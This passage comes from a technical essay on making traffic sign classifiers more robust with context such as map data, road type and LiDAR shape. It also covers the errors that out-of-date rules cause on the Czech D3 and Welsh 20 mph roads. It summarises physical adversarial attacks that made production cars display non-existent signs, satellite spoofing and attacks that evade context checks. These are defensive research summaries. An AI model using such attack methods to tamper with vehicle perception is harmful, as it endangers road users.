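Another sound method is to mask the labels for each noisy copy before the vote. The proof holds for any classifier, including one with a built-in mask. But the mask moves the votes for 85 to other labels. The radius is 0.85 if they all go to 35, but only 0.27 if they all go to 45, which is slightly worse than with no list.

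Both methods assume that the attacker can't change the list by changing the image. That is true of a list based on satellite position, but not of one based on a shape the camera detected.

Even a sound radius covers only faint changes. A radius of 0.57 rules out an attack that changes 1,000 pixel values by four steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, but turning ten white pixels black is a change of more than 3. The certificate offers no guarantee against the tape in McAfee's experiment or most other things stuck on signs.

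### Shape from a laser scanner

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) measures how much a constraint increases the certified radius for real signs. The system first determines a sign's shape and then chooses only among signs of that shape. KEMLP's shape detectors used the camera image, but here the shape comes from LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser light. Stickers change a sign's colours but hardly change its distance from the car. When the researchers tested this with a real scanner, even large stickers had no effect on the measured shape.

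They spent about 40 hours finding and cropping signs in recordings from the German city of Karlsruhe, which gave them 3,138 signs with both a picture and a laser scan. The shape classifier was right 98.01% of the time. They then compared the sign classifier's results when it could choose from all 43 German labels with its results when it could choose only from labels of the correct shape. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee.

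| Signs | Noise (σ) | Average radius, all labels | Average radius, one shape | Certified accuracy, all labels | Certified accuracy, one shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.090 | 77.74% | 79.25% |
| Circular | 0.5 | 1.620 | 1.642 | 56.54% | 58.39% |
| Circular | 1.0 | 2.327 | 2.400 | 31.69% | 35.47% |
| Triangular | 0.25 | 1.107 | 1.127 | 71.60% | 76.45% |
| Triangular | 0.5 | 1.641 | 1.659 | 50.67% | 58.94% |
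| Triangular | 1.0 | 2.223 | 2.233 | 20.41% | 32.78% |

The average radius grew by only 0.4% to 3%. For circular signs, the researchers explain that the runner-up label was usually another circular sign, so limiting the labels by shape didn't remove it. Certified accuracy rose more, especially for triangular signs, but it was still low. At σ = 0.5, about four in ten signs had a wrong label or no guarantee even when the labels were limited by shape.

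The real benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe renormalising the probabilities before they calculate the radius, and note that this increases the radius even when the runner-up stays on the list. The proof doesn't support that part of the increase. The table's results also depend on the shape being known. In use, the shape classifier would put about 2% of signs in the wrong group, and each of those would be a wrongful exclusion. According to a footnote, the system's overall certified accuracy was "comparable" to the ordinary classifier's.

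The laser scan can also be attacked. In simulations, small shifts in the measured points made a shape classifier report a triangle in 98% of attempts and a diamond in 32%. The researchers estimate that an attacker would have to move parts of the sign's surface by up to about one to three centimetres. They expect people to notice this, though a driver passing at speed probably wouldn't. They did not study attacks that interfere with the scanner itself.

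Splitting the labels into groups can also make a classifier less robust. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the researchers used software to group the digits by similarity, with 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in one group and the rest in another. One network picked the group and another picked the digit. Under attack, this system labelled 84.72% of the images correctly, compared with 87.13% for a single network. The same approach helped on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where separating living things from objects raised accuracy under attack from 38.77% to 45.46%.

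In both cases the networks that picked the group used the same image as the networks that picked the label, so the attacker had two chances to cause an error. The split helps only if it makes the final choice easier by enough to outweigh that risk. With the digits, an attacker who could target only one of the networks did worse against the split system, which then got 90.42% right. Context from a separate source would give a sign classifier a similar advantage, but only while the attacker can't tamper with that source.

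### Do highways never have stop signs?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran a small test with location as a second rule. They matched the recorded positions to OpenStreetMap, a public map, and at certain places limited the circular signs to speed limits. The certified radius grew further, and accuracy didn't fall. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart. The test also covered only a handful of locations in one city, which isn't enough to tell how often such a rule would exclude a real sign.

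Two examples are given to justify the approach: a highway can't have stop signs, and an intersection won't have a speed limit sign. Both are unsafe as hard constraints. In the United States, "highway" includes many rural roads that cross other roads at the same level, and some of those crossings have stop signs. Even on a motorway, workers may hold up a stop sign at roadworks, and a driver may have to stop at a toll booth or a border. If the rule excluded "stop" in these places, the classifier couldn't output the label that matters most, even without an attacker.

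The rule about intersections is worse, because authorities often put a speed limit sign just after a junction so that drivers who have turned in can see it. In Czechia, a posted limit ends at the next junction, so they have to repeat the sign there for the limit to continue.

A rule limited to motorways, away from roadworks, exits and toll booths, would be easier to defend but would catch less tampering. The paper also illustrates a more basic risk of writing rules from memory, since it wrongly describes German stop signs as hexagonal and yellow signs in Germany as only ever speed limits.

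### Attacks on the context

If the list of valid labels depends on the car's position, an attacker can also target the position. Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground, and a false signal can mislead a receiver. If the receiver wrongly places a car on a motorway when it is in a German village, the list again includes 110, 120 and 130, and a tampered sign can be classified as one of them.

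An attacker can also cause the opposite error, the rejection of a genuine sign, without tampering with any sign. If a false signal places a car on an ordinary road when it is on the motorway, the car rejects genuine 120 signs, just as it would after an accidental position error. The constraint creates this weakness, because the camera alone reads signs without using the car's position.

An altered map could affect every car that downloads it, but it is easier to guard against, since the manufacturer controls the updates and can sign them digitally and compare each version with the last. A sudden change in the road type of a whole district should stand out. Public maps need more checking before a manufacturer uses them for hard constraints, because strangers can edit them.

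The car can check its satellite position against its own speed and steering, which a false satellite signal doesn't affect. If it was in Dublin a minute ago, for example, it can't be in Munich now. Where the evidence conflicts, the car can fall back on the combined list of valid labels for all the possible places, but this also helps an attacker, who can lengthen the list just by making the position uncertain.

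Zimmer and colleagues doubt that map data would do much to stop their attack, partly because maps are often missing or outdated. They also expect that a car would probably brake if it read a 20 sign where the map gave 80, although they didn't test this. If they are right, an attacker who wants to make cars brake doesn't need a plausible label, because a conflict with the map is enough. A mask could prevent the braking by removing the 20, but it would also remove a real 20 at roadworks.

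### Changing the whole scene

Some defences use context from the picture itself. One that Yin, Li and colleagues studied learns from ordinary images what usually appears near an object, such as a stop sign, and raises an alarm if the surroundings don't fit the label. If an attacker makes a classifier read a stop sign at a junction as a speed limit sign, the defence detects the attack because the junction doesn't fit the new label. This check worked very well against earlier attacks.

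Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, then designed an attack to evade the check. It made small changes across the whole image so that the detector mislabeled the target object and the surroundings appeared to fit the wrong label. In most of their experiments, the attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and got past the check more than 80% of the time. They also considered an attacker who knows how the check works but has no access to the actual networks, and so trains substitutes to design the attack.

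These were digital attacks on collections of everyday photographs. On a real road, the attacker would have to control much more of the camera's view than a single sign, so the success rates are a poor guide to roadside tampering. The attacks do show that using a different part of the image isn't enough to make a check independent. A list of valid labels based on satellite position avoids this particular problem, because altering the image doesn't affect the position reading.

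### Tests on commercial cars

Most attack research uses classifiers that anyone can download, and the results don't carry over reliably to cars on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; security conference NDSS, 2025) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions but didn't generalise to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

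One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store each sign they recognise, together with its location. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to prevent recognition during the car's whole approach, whereas a brief success is enough to make a false sign appear.

Creating a false sign can be much easier than hiding a real one. Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures of a sign as the car approaches, and the car stores the sign after recognizing it once. If the pictures are independent, an attack that hides the sign in 95% of pictures has only a 21% chance of hiding it in all 30. An attack that creates a false sign in 10% of pictures has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, successive pictures are much more alike, and a car may require several recognitions, so the real gap is probably smaller.

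The software should check that a sign's label is valid in the current context before the car stores it. If the software checks labels only when it displays them, a false label could stay in memory and take effect when the context changes.

Later work supports the concern about false signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made images that look like street art or advertising to people but like traffic signs to a classifier. They drove production cars from two leading brands past the images, ten times for each arrangement, and cleared the car's memory between runs. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign that didn't exist. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such an image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

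The drives took place on one sunny afternoon. The researchers recorded only what the cars displayed, so the drives don't show whether the cars would have braked. In a separate computer simulation, a vehicle stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs.

A list of valid labels would have blocked some of these false signs. The EU catalogue has no 5 km/h sign for Ireland or Belgium, so a list based on it would exclude that label there. But Germany's list includes 5 km/h on every type of road, and "children crossing" is valid on almost any street, so the list would rarely block false signs in those cases.

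Measuring the sign's shape with a laser scanner might help more. When Ma and colleagues made false stop signs without the octagonal shape, the classifier still recognised 62% of them as stop signs. If such an image were on the back of a van, a scanner would detect the van's flat rear door rather than an octagon. A false sign on an octagonal board would still pass this check.

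## What is lost when a sign is new or the rules are out of date

When a hard constraint removes a label, the classifier can no longer assign that label by mistake, but it also can't recognize the sign when it is actually there. Tighter rules therefore tend to raise both constraint coverage and the number of wrongful exclusions. Masking reduces total errors only if it corrects more wrong readings than it suppresses correct ones.

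### How many wrongful exclusions a mask can afford

Suppose a car's classifier labels 10,000 signs with 98% accuracy. It makes 200 errors, and in 60 of them the wrong label is not on the valid list, so the constraint coverage is 30%. The mask corrects 45 of these 60 errors and replaces the other 15 wrong labels with different wrong labels.

The classifier read the remaining 9,800 signs correctly. If the list leaves out the true label for a share *w* of them, the mask turns 9,800*w* correct readings into errors. Gains and losses are equal when

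$$9{,}800\,w = 45, \qquad w \approx 0.46\%$$

or about one sign in 218. More generally, if *e* is the classifier's error rate, *κ* the constraint coverage and *q* the share of covered errors that the mask corrects, the break-even point is

$$w^* = \frac{e\,\kappa\,q}{1-e}$$

The more accurate the classifier, the fewer mistakes the rules can contain before the mask does more harm than good. With the same coverage and the same share of corrections, the mask breaks even at a rule error rate of 2.5% for a classifier with 90% accuracy and 0.11% for one with 99.5% accuracy. A useful mask could therefore become harmful if a manufacturer improves the classifier without updating the rules.

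The formula assumes that the classifier is as accurate on wrongly excluded signs as on the others. This is often false for a new sign. If the classifier has no label for the sign, it cannot classify it correctly even without the mask, so the mask causes no extra errors.

A developer also has to decide how strict the list should be. Here are three invented lists for the same 10,000 signs:

| The list depends on | Constraint coverage | Errors corrected | Correct readings suppressed | Effect on total errors |
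|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 12% | 18 | 2 | 16 fewer |
| Country and road type | 30% | 45 | 15 | 30 fewer |
| Country, road type and a range around the map limit | 55% | 80 | 90 | 10 more |

The strictest list has the highest coverage, but it is the only one that makes the car read signs less accurately. Adding the map limit corrects 35 more errors but suppresses 75 more correct readings. A developer should judge each rule by what it adds, because a list can help overall even if one of its rules does more harm than good. The same test works for a single label. Excluding 130 on ordinary German roads helps if it corrects more false readings of 130 than it suppresses correct ones.

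### Weighting the errors by harm

These counts treat all errors as equally bad. Let *G* be the average harm that a correction prevents and *L* the average harm that a suppressed reading causes. The mask in the first example then pays only if

$$45\,G > 9{,}800\,w\,L$$

so the break-even point becomes 0.46% × *G*/*L*. If a suppressed reading does five times as much harm as a correction prevents, the list can wrongly exclude only about 0.09% of true labels.

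Weighting errors by harm also gives the mask some credit for the 15 errors it changes but doesn't correct, since reading a 35 mph sign as 45 is less dangerous than reading it as 85.

When the rules wrongly exclude the correct label, the harm depends on which label replaces it. If they exclude a high speed limit, the car usually reports a lower one and the driver gets a needless warning. If they exclude a low limit, such as a 40 at motorway roadworks, the car reports a higher one and may drive too fast past the workers. A rule that excludes speed limits above a maximum is therefore usually safer than one that excludes limits below a minimum, although braking for a limit that is much too low is also dangerous.

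The harm from missing a real sign differs most from the harm of reporting a false one when the sign tells a driver to stop or turn back. Suppose that, among a million signs on motorways, the classifier misreads 20 as "stop" and correctly reads two real stop signs. Excluding "stop" on motorways corrects 15 of the misreadings and suppresses the two correct readings, so the classifier makes 13 fewer errors. But the rule does more harm than good if missing a real stop sign is more than 7.5 times as harmful as reporting a false one. In a car that only displays signs, the ratio is probably much higher, because a false stop sign on the screen does little damage. In a car that brakes by itself, a false stop sign on a motorway could cause a crash, so it is less clear whether the rule helps.

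A rule that excludes "no entry" on motorways can suppress the warning when a driver needs it. A driver who turns into a motorway exit by mistake will pass "no entry" signs while the map places the car on the motorway. The classifier would then exclude the correct label just as the car starts to drive against the traffic.

Developers should therefore never exclude "stop" or "no entry". The same probably applies to "give way" and, in lorries, to height limits. Developers can still require stronger evidence before the vehicle brakes for one of these signs.

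### A 150 sign in a country whose list ends at 130

In the European Commission's 2021 catalogue, the Czech speed limit signs run from 20 to 130 km/h in steps of ten. In October 2025, 150 km/h signs appeared on a 47-kilometre stretch of the D3 motorway in South Bohemia.

The sources differ on the exact date. A transport ministry statement in ParlamentníListy.cz's *MD* gives 1 October. Filip Týc of the Czech road directorate, which operates the signs, gives 5 October at 9:00 in *Aktuální informace o činnosti NDIC* (2025). The later date is more credible because it comes from the operator and includes the hour. The accident figures in Infostart's *Vajon mik a tapasztalatok a 150 kilométer per órás, megemelt sebességhatárral kapcsolatban?* (2026) also start from that date.

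The catalogue still does not seem to include 150. The 2023 amendment corrected only the German and Lithuanian versions, according to Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2023/1675*. There is no evidence of a later amendment that adds 150.

A manufacturer that relies on the catalogue may therefore never learn of the new sign. The regulation requires data updates when the catalogue changes, but here it hasn't changed. The approval test might not reveal the gap either. Testers choose at least three different numerical signs, and the manufacturer documents how the system handles the others in the catalogue, so a car could pass without ever reading a 150 sign.

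Suppose the classifier has a label for 150 and the image of the sign is clear. It gives 150 a probability of 0.96, 50 a probability of 0.03 because the two signs share digits, and 130 the remaining 0.01. A list copied from the catalogue includes 50, which the Czech table doesn't tie to any type of road. The mask removes 150, so the car misreads a sign it would otherwise have read correctly. The system outputs 50 with 75% confidence, which is enough for a system like Edge-TSR to lock the label.

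If the mask chooses 50, a car that warns by sound under the European Commission's rules would alert a driver legally doing 150 km/h after about three seconds. A car that controls its own speed could slow down by up to 3 metres per second every second, reaching 50 km/h in just over nine seconds unless the driver pressed the accelerator harder. If the mask chose 130 instead, the driver would get only a needless warning after about five seconds. Whether any cars on sale behave like this depends on rules that manufacturers rarely publish.

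Map data can't solve the problem on this stretch of the D3 motorway, because the limit changes with the conditions. *Technická zpráva Dálnice D3, Zvýšení nejvyšší dovolené rychlosti na 150 km/h* (Ščerba, 2025) describes 21 pairs of signs made of rotating prisms. Each sign can show 150, 100 or nothing, and a blank sign means the usual 130. The software updates the limit every five minutes. It turns off the 150 when traffic exceeds 1,500 vehicles an hour and can show 100 in ice or thick fog. It shows 150 again only once traffic has fallen to 1,350, which keeps the signs from switching back and forth.

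The 150 km/h signs on part of the D3 were active for about two of the first six months, according to iDNES.cz's *Zvýšení rychlostního limitu na 150 km/h na části D3 řidičům nestačí*. A map that stored 130 would have been wrong for about a third of those six months, and one that stored 150 for about two-thirds. Use of the higher limit also varied greatly by season. Infostart reports that the signs showed 150 for at least an hour on 269 days of the first year, but for only about 1% of the time in January.

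Adding 150 to the list lets the car read the sign but doesn't help it detect when the limit ends. A blank sign has no number for the classifier to read, and most cars ignore the Czech rule that a limit ends at the next junction, so a car might keep showing 150 after the limit has returned to 130.

The new rule may also be temporary. According to Infostart, the ministry will decide in December 2026 whether to keep the 150 limit. Novinky's *Je stopadesátka na dálnici bezpečná?* reports that a refusal would also rule out 150 on the other stretches under consideration. These include parts of the D11 and D1 motorways, according to ROADPOL's *First Czech 150 km/h Motorway Section Raising Road Safety Questions*. A manufacturer could allow 150 only between kilometres 84 and 131 of the D3, but would then have to change the rule for every new stretch. Allowing it on all Czech motorways is simpler,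 but the mask then no longer prevents a 130 sign from being misread as 150 on the rest of the network.

### From 30 to 20 in Wales, and sometimes back

In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on restricted roads, which are mostly residential streets with street lights, from 30 to 20 mph. Both were already legal limits there, so a list of British speed limits needed no change. The new default caused problems for maps and any rule that relied on them.

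BBC's *20mph* gives an estimate that 7,700 of the almost 22,000 miles of road in Wales were due to change to a 20mph limit. The navigation company Garmin told the BBC that it updated its street maps up to twice a year. Nation.Cymru's *Drivers ‘risk fines’ as old sat navs miss Wales’ 20mph zones* (2025) reports a warning from the price comparison site MoneySuperMarket that many built-in navigation systems still had the old limits in May 2025, 20 months after the change. The same article reports that speeding offences in north Wales rose from 62,742 in 2023 to 97,088 in 2024. This rise is weak evidence that outdated maps led to speeding, because a lower limit alone puts more drivers over it.

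Some roads later went back to a 30 mph limit. The Welsh Government gave local authorities new guidance in July 2024 on which roads could change back (Welsh Government, 2021; web page since updated).

The 2008 rule that the true limit never exceeds the map's allows for a lowered limit but rules out a raised one. When a road's limit drops from 30 to 20 and the map still shows 30, the car reports a clear 20 sign correctly but can misread a blurred one. If a blurred sign scores 0.55 for 20 and 0.42 for 30, the weight of 0.7 for labels that differ from the map reduces the score for 20 to 0.385, and the car wrongly reports 30.

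When a road's speed limit returns to 30 but the map still lists 20, the rule excludes 30. The car then reports 20 or less, however clear the sign is.

Partly updated map data can be worse than old data. If a driver has never updated the map, it still has the old limit of 30, and the car reads the restored 30 sign correctly. If the driver last updated the map in early 2024, it has a limit of 20, and the rule makes the car reject the sign.

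| Rule | D3 shows 150, map says 130 | Road drops to 20, map says 30 | Road returns to 30, map says 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only limits on the country's list | Excludes 150 until someone adds it | Allows 20 | Allows 30 |
| Only the map's limit | Excludes 150 | Excludes 20 | Excludes 30 |
| No limit above the map's (2008) | Excludes 150 | Allows 20, but favours 30 | Excludes 30 |

The 2008 rule might also fail the EU's approval test. On public roads, the test signs have to differ from the ones that are normally there, and the car's map must not contain their positions. If the testers put up an 80 sign where the map shows 50, a car with this rule couldn't read it.

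If a car's classifier suppresses its reading of the 20 mph sign at the edge of a Welsh town, the car may not pass another until it leaves. The Welsh Government explains that 20 mph areas have no repeater signs, the smaller signs that remind drivers of a limit.

### Why repeated errors are worse than scattered ones

A rule that wrongly excludes the correct label affects every car that uses it, in the same place and every time, while glare and blur affect different cars at different signs. A break-even calculation leaves out this difference because it counts a wrongful exclusion and an ordinary misreading as one error each.

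The D3 has ten pairs of signs in the direction of Prague. Suppose that 1,000 cars an hour drive that way while the signs show 150, and that one in ten has a list without 150. These 100 cars produce 1,000 wrong readings an hour, all on the same 47 kilometres. These errors are a tiny share of all the signs that European cars read. A manufacturer could therefore calculate a national or European average, find that wrongful exclusions are far below 0.46%, and conclude correctly that the mask reduces total errors, even though it causes an error at every 150 sign on this road for cars whose list lacks 150.

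The usual ways of recovering from a mistake also fail when the error repeats. If a classifier misreads 2% of signs independently, it misreads two in a row only 0.04% of the time, so the next sign usually corrects the error. But a car whose list lacks 150 gets all ten signs wrong. Voting across several camera frames doesn't help either, because the mask removes the right answer from every frame. Someone who commutes on the road sees the same error every day and may well switch the warnings off, losing them on roads where they work.

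Many cars can also make the same mistake at the same sign. If one car slows down because of glare, the drivers behind it can usually react. Several cars that read 150 as 50 and brake in the same traffic are a greater risk than they would be on separate roads.

The mask also hides evidence that the rule is wrong. A manufacturer that collects only the final labels from its cars will find thousands of readings of 50 or 130 on the D3 and none of 150. If it updates the list from these counts, they will seem to confirm that 150 doesn't occur. The same can happen with maps. If cameras with the 2008 rule report 20 on a Welsh road that has returned to 30, and the map company uses their reports, the map will stay wrong because its own error produced those reports.

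To avoid this, the car should also record the label it would have reported without the mask. If 28 out of 30 cars independently read 150 at the same place, blur is a very unlikely explanation. Tampering is still possible, but if 150 appears at 21 places along one motorway within a few days, a change in the law is much more likely. The EU regulation restricts storing and sending data about specific incidents of speeding, so the report should contain the sign and its location but not the car's speed.

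### Hard and soft constraints when signs change quickly

A soft constraint could preserve the correct reading in the D3 example. If labels outside the list keep one-twentieth of their probability, 150 scores 0.048, 50 scores 0.03 and 130 scores 0.01, so the car correctly ranks 150 first. But after renormalisation the probability of 150 is only 55%, too low for Edge-TSR to lock. In a blurrier view, with initial probabilities of 0.80 for 150 and 0.15 for 50, the soft constraint would wrongly pick 50.

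In return, a soft constraint corrects fewer ordinary errors, because some misreadings are just as confident as correct readings. Suppose that it corrects 36 of the 60 implausible errors in the first example instead of 45, and suppresses only a fifth of the correct readings whose labels are off the list. It then breaks even at

$$w = \frac{36}{9{,}800 \times 0.2} \approx 1.8\%$$

which is four times the mask's break-even point. The mask is still the better choice if the list is very accurate. With these invented numbers, it makes fewer errors than the soft constraint as long as the list wrongly excludes less than about 0.11% of true labels.

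Soft constraints go out of date too. Suppose a manufacturer counted signs in Welsh towns before September 2023 and found nine 30s for every 20. A 20 sign now gives the classifier probabilities of 0.85 for 20 and 0.15 for 30, and both labels were equally common in training. Weighting them by the old counts gives

$$20:\; 0.85 \times 0.1 = 0.085 \qquad\quad 30:\; 0.15 \times 0.9 = 0.135$$

and the car reports 30. Very clear 20 signs still get through, however, so the manufacturer can see from the car's reports that 20 has become more common. A mask that excluded 20 would hide this.

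Roadworks are a strong reason to use soft constraints. The Czech road directorate has six sets of eight portable electronic signs, which it installs where it expects queues (Týc). Workers can move them to another site, so a map can't reliably show where they will be. The EU test includes signs at unmapped positions to check that a car recognises temporary signs at roadworks.

A rule that predicts a variable sign from the conditions that control it can exclude the number actually on the sign. On the D3, for example, the software is meant to turn off the 150 in fog, so a developer might exclude 150 whenever the car detects fog. But Týc reports that the software wasn't sensitive enough in the first autumn and that local fog is common on this stretch. Some signs may therefore have shown 150 in fog, when the rule would have excluded it.

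To choose between a hard and a soft constraint, a developer can compare how quickly the signs can change with how quickly the cars can be updated. A country's highest speed limit usually changes with plenty of notice. According to ROADPOL, an amendment to the Czech traffic law permitted 150 km/h the year before the signs appeared, so manufacturers had time to add the label. A hard maximum for the whole country is therefore reasonable if someone follows the legislation and the cars receive updates before a new law takes effect. The limit on a street can change with a local decision, the limit at roadworks in a day, and a variable sign in minutes. Rules about these should only lower a label's weight, because a manufacturer can't update every car in time.

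## What to do when the camera and the context disagree

Several journalists at the Czech motoring site Auto.cz complained that their new cars, including a Fiat Panda and an Audi Q7, ignored the 150 km/h signs on the D3 motorway. According to their article, the cars lacked the latest data, and the software couldn't show a number above 130 because Czech law used to allow no higher limit. The article also reports that cars displayed 140 or 200 in places with no such limit.

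A reading above 130 can therefore be a real sign or a mistake, and software that deletes it cannot find out which. The valid mass, the probability on valid labels before masking, measures how strong the conflict is but not what caused it. In the earlier D3 example, the classifier gave 150 a probability of 0.96, and the mask replaced it with 50. Suppose that for a taped 35 mph sign on a city street, the classifier gives 0.96 to 85, 0.03 to 35 and 0.01 to 45. In both cases, the valid mass is 0.04 and the mask reports the best valid label with 75% confidence. That label is right on the city street but wrong by 100 km/h on the D3.

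### A procedure with four outcomes

When the classifier's first choice isn't on the list of labels that are valid in context, the software can accept the highest-scoring label on the list, accept the first choice anyway, reject both, or look again in later frames. To choose, a developer needs to know how often each label is wrong and how harmful a missing label is compared with a wrong one. If a missing label is a fifth as harmful as a wrong one, the software should reject any label that is wrong more than 20% of the time.

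The earlier example of 10,000 signs included 60 misreadings whose labels were off the list. Suppose the list also wrongly excludes 20 signs that the classifier read correctly, so the camera and the list conflict 80 times. With invented numbers, a test drive past known signs might sort these conflicts as follows:

| Type of conflict | Misread signs | Real signs missing from the list | Camera's label wrong | Constrained label wrong |
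|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid mass of 0.2 or more | 36 | 2 | 36 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| Valid mass below 0.2, poor image | 19 | 4 | 19 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| Valid mass below 0.2, clear image | 5 | 14 | 5 of 19 | 16 of 19 |

A low valid mass is a poor test by itself, since 24 of the 42 conflicts below 0.2 are misreadings and 18 are real signs. Image quality separates the two groups better. A "poor" image could be one that is heavily blurred or less than 30 pixels wide. These numbers lead to a simple procedure:

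1. If the valid mass is at least 0.2, accept the constrained label. It is wrong 18% of the time, just under the 20% limit.
2. If the valid mass is lower and the image is poor, look again. Both labels are wrong more than half the time. If no better view comes, reject.
3. If the valid mass is lower and the image is clear, get a second reading from separate software, such as a digit reader. Accept the camera's label if the second reading agrees with it, and otherwise reject.

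Without the second reading, the camera's label would be wrong in 26% of the clear cases, so rejecting it would be better. If the second reading matches the camera's label for 13 of the 14 real signs and one of the five misreadings, the software accepts 14 labels, of which only one is wrong.

Even if looking again never helps, the procedure produces only eight wrong labels and 28 rejections in the 80 conflicts. The rejections do as much harm as 5.6 wrong labels, so the total harm is equivalent to 13.6 wrong labels. In the same conflicts, a plain mask produces 35 wrong labels and the camera alone produces 60.

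The right thresholds depend on the road. On the D3, nearly every clear reading of 150 comes from a real sign, but in a town with an accurate list, nearly every clear reading that conflicts with the list is a mistake or the result of an attack. Tape that turns a 3 into an 8 would probably fool a digit reader too. A car should therefore be more cautious with an off-list label than with a valid one. It could display the number but not speed up until the map, another sign or an update confirms it.

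The European Commission's rules for ISA leave the car some time to look again. A car has to recognise a numerical sign only if the sign is in clear view for at least one second, and it has until two seconds after passing the sign to determine the limit. More frames help only if they are better than the earlier ones, so ten more taken through a dirty windscreen add almost nothing.

The rules also require the car to show a special signal in certain situations where it can't determine the limit, and to put a question mark beside any assumed limit it displays. The speeding warning is mandatory only when the car has determined a limit, so rejecting a reading can also spare the driver a false alarm. But a manufacturer can't reject readings too freely, because in the approval drive the car has to determine the correct limit over at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance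 on each type of road.

### Rejecting images unlike the training data

The classifier can't pick out the correct label for a blurred 30 sign, although that label is on its list. A 150 sign may have no correct label on the list even when the image is sharp, which makes it an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the classifier's training.

*Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (Masana, Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) divides these inputs into anomalies, such as a patch of background, and novelties, such as a local sign missing from the training data. Novelties are harder to detect because they resemble signs the classifier has labels for.

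An experiment with a network trained only on handwritten 2s, 6s and 7s illustrates this. Training placed images of the same digit close together and images of different digits far apart, so that distance could replace softmax confidence. Photographs and random noise ended up away from all three groups, but the new digits 1, 5 and 9 were still too close. They separated only when the training also included 0, 3, 4 and 8 as examples of what didn't belong. A developer could hold back some types of sign to use as such examples.

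The classifier's confidence is a weak guide to unfamiliar signs. The system that Mishra and colleagues built mistook a decorative board for a direction sign with 89% confidence, but it gave an unfamiliar directional board the correct label, "direction", with only 50%. Any confidence threshold high enough to reject the wrong label would also reject the correct one.

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, add rules about shape and colour. Three separate networks predict a sign's label, shape and colour. The rules allow only 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations, one for each type of sign in the German benchmark. The system rejects an image if the predicted combination breaks a rule or if the networks' combined confidence is too low.

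The researchers mixed German signs with pictures of textures, scenes and everyday objects. They then measured how many genuine signs each method rejected at the threshold where it caught 95% of the unrelated pictures:

| Method | Genuine signs rejected |
|---|---|
| Confidence of the label network | 2.54% |
| Average confidence of all three networks | 0.99% |
| Average confidence plus the rules | 0.60% |
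| The same, plus a network trained to tell signs from other objects | 0.13% |

Most of the improvement over the label network came from using three networks, but the rules still removed about 40% of the remaining false rejections. The rules alone never caught as many as 95% of the unrelated pictures, and the scores imply that they missed roughly a quarter. One picture that passed every check was round and blue, like a real "keep left" sign, and was given that label with 96% confidence.

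The rules also caught some misread signs. The label network classified a partly hidden sign as "keep right" with 96% confidence, but the other networks detected a yellow square, so the system rejected the label.

However, the test provides little evidence about new signs, because none of the outliers were traffic signs. Rules about shape and colour are good at catching anomalies, but most new signs use an existing shape and colour. For example, if the label network reads a 150 sign as 50, the other two networks will correctly detect a red circle, which is what the rule for a 50 sign requires.

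Strict rules also depend on accurate networks. On photographs of primates, where the label network was wrong 18.6% of the time, adding the rules made the system worse at detecting outliers than it was with average confidence alone.

In a follow-up, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) gave each rule a weight learned from the training data, so that a broken rule raises an image's outlier score instead of causing automatic rejection. This helped a great deal with photographs of faces, where rules such as "people with grey hair are not young" have exceptions, but made little difference for German signs. In the new experiments, the strict rules rejected 0.48% of genuine signs and the weighted rules 0.54%, compared with 0.86% for average confidence without rules.

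Kirchheim and Ortmeier also tested one shared network for label, shape and colour, which a manufacturer might use to save computing time. The share of genuine signs rejected under the strict rules rose from 0.48% to 60%. Under the weighted rules it was 3.67%, slightly more than the 3.28% without any rules. The check is useful only if the three predictions don't all fail together.

### Measuring how well the attributes fit

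Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, replace the yes-or-no check with a distance. They describe each German sign by its shape (5 options), colour (4), pictogram (29), number (9) and whether it is crossed out (2). Each sign has one value in each group, so its description is a vector of 49 numbers, five of which are 1 and the rest 0. A linear formula estimates the same 49 numbers from the last hidden layer of the sign classifier. If $s_{\text{pred}}$ is this estimate and $s_y$ is the description of the reported label, the semantic distance is

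$$d = 1 - \frac{s_{\text{pred}} \cdot s_y}{\lVert s_{\text{pred}} \rVert\,\lVert s_y \rVert}$$

The value of *d* is 0 when two descriptions match perfectly and 1 when they have nothing in common. The software rejects a label if *d* is above a chosen threshold.

If the estimate matches the label in four groups but clearly shows a different value in the fifth, *d* is 0.2. If it is evenly split between 60 and 80 and the label is 60, *d* is only about 0.05. The number group has no value for 150. If a 150 sign activates none of its nine values, *d* is about 0.11, and a threshold of 0.1 would narrowly reject the label. But if the sign activates the value for 50 and the classifier also reports 50, *d* is 0 and the wrong label passes.

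Brunner and colleagues tested how well semantic distance detects misread signs. Their classifier was 99.27% accurate, which left roughly 100 errors among 12,630 test images. Semantic distance detected them almost as well as the best method, Monte Carlo dropout, and needs only one run of the network. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 100 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. Softmax confidence worked well for most errors but couldn't flag the last few, because the network had given those wrong labels 100% confidence.

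The attributes can also help explain an error. The classifier sometimes classified "end of no overtaking" as "no overtaking". The estimated attributes were "round, red, crossed out, cars, no number", a combination that no real sign has. The unexpected red suggested that the likely cause was the coloured fringes a lens can produce.

All these errors were misreadings of known signs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects new signs. The attributes also come from the same network as the label, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

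### Reading "150" without a label for it

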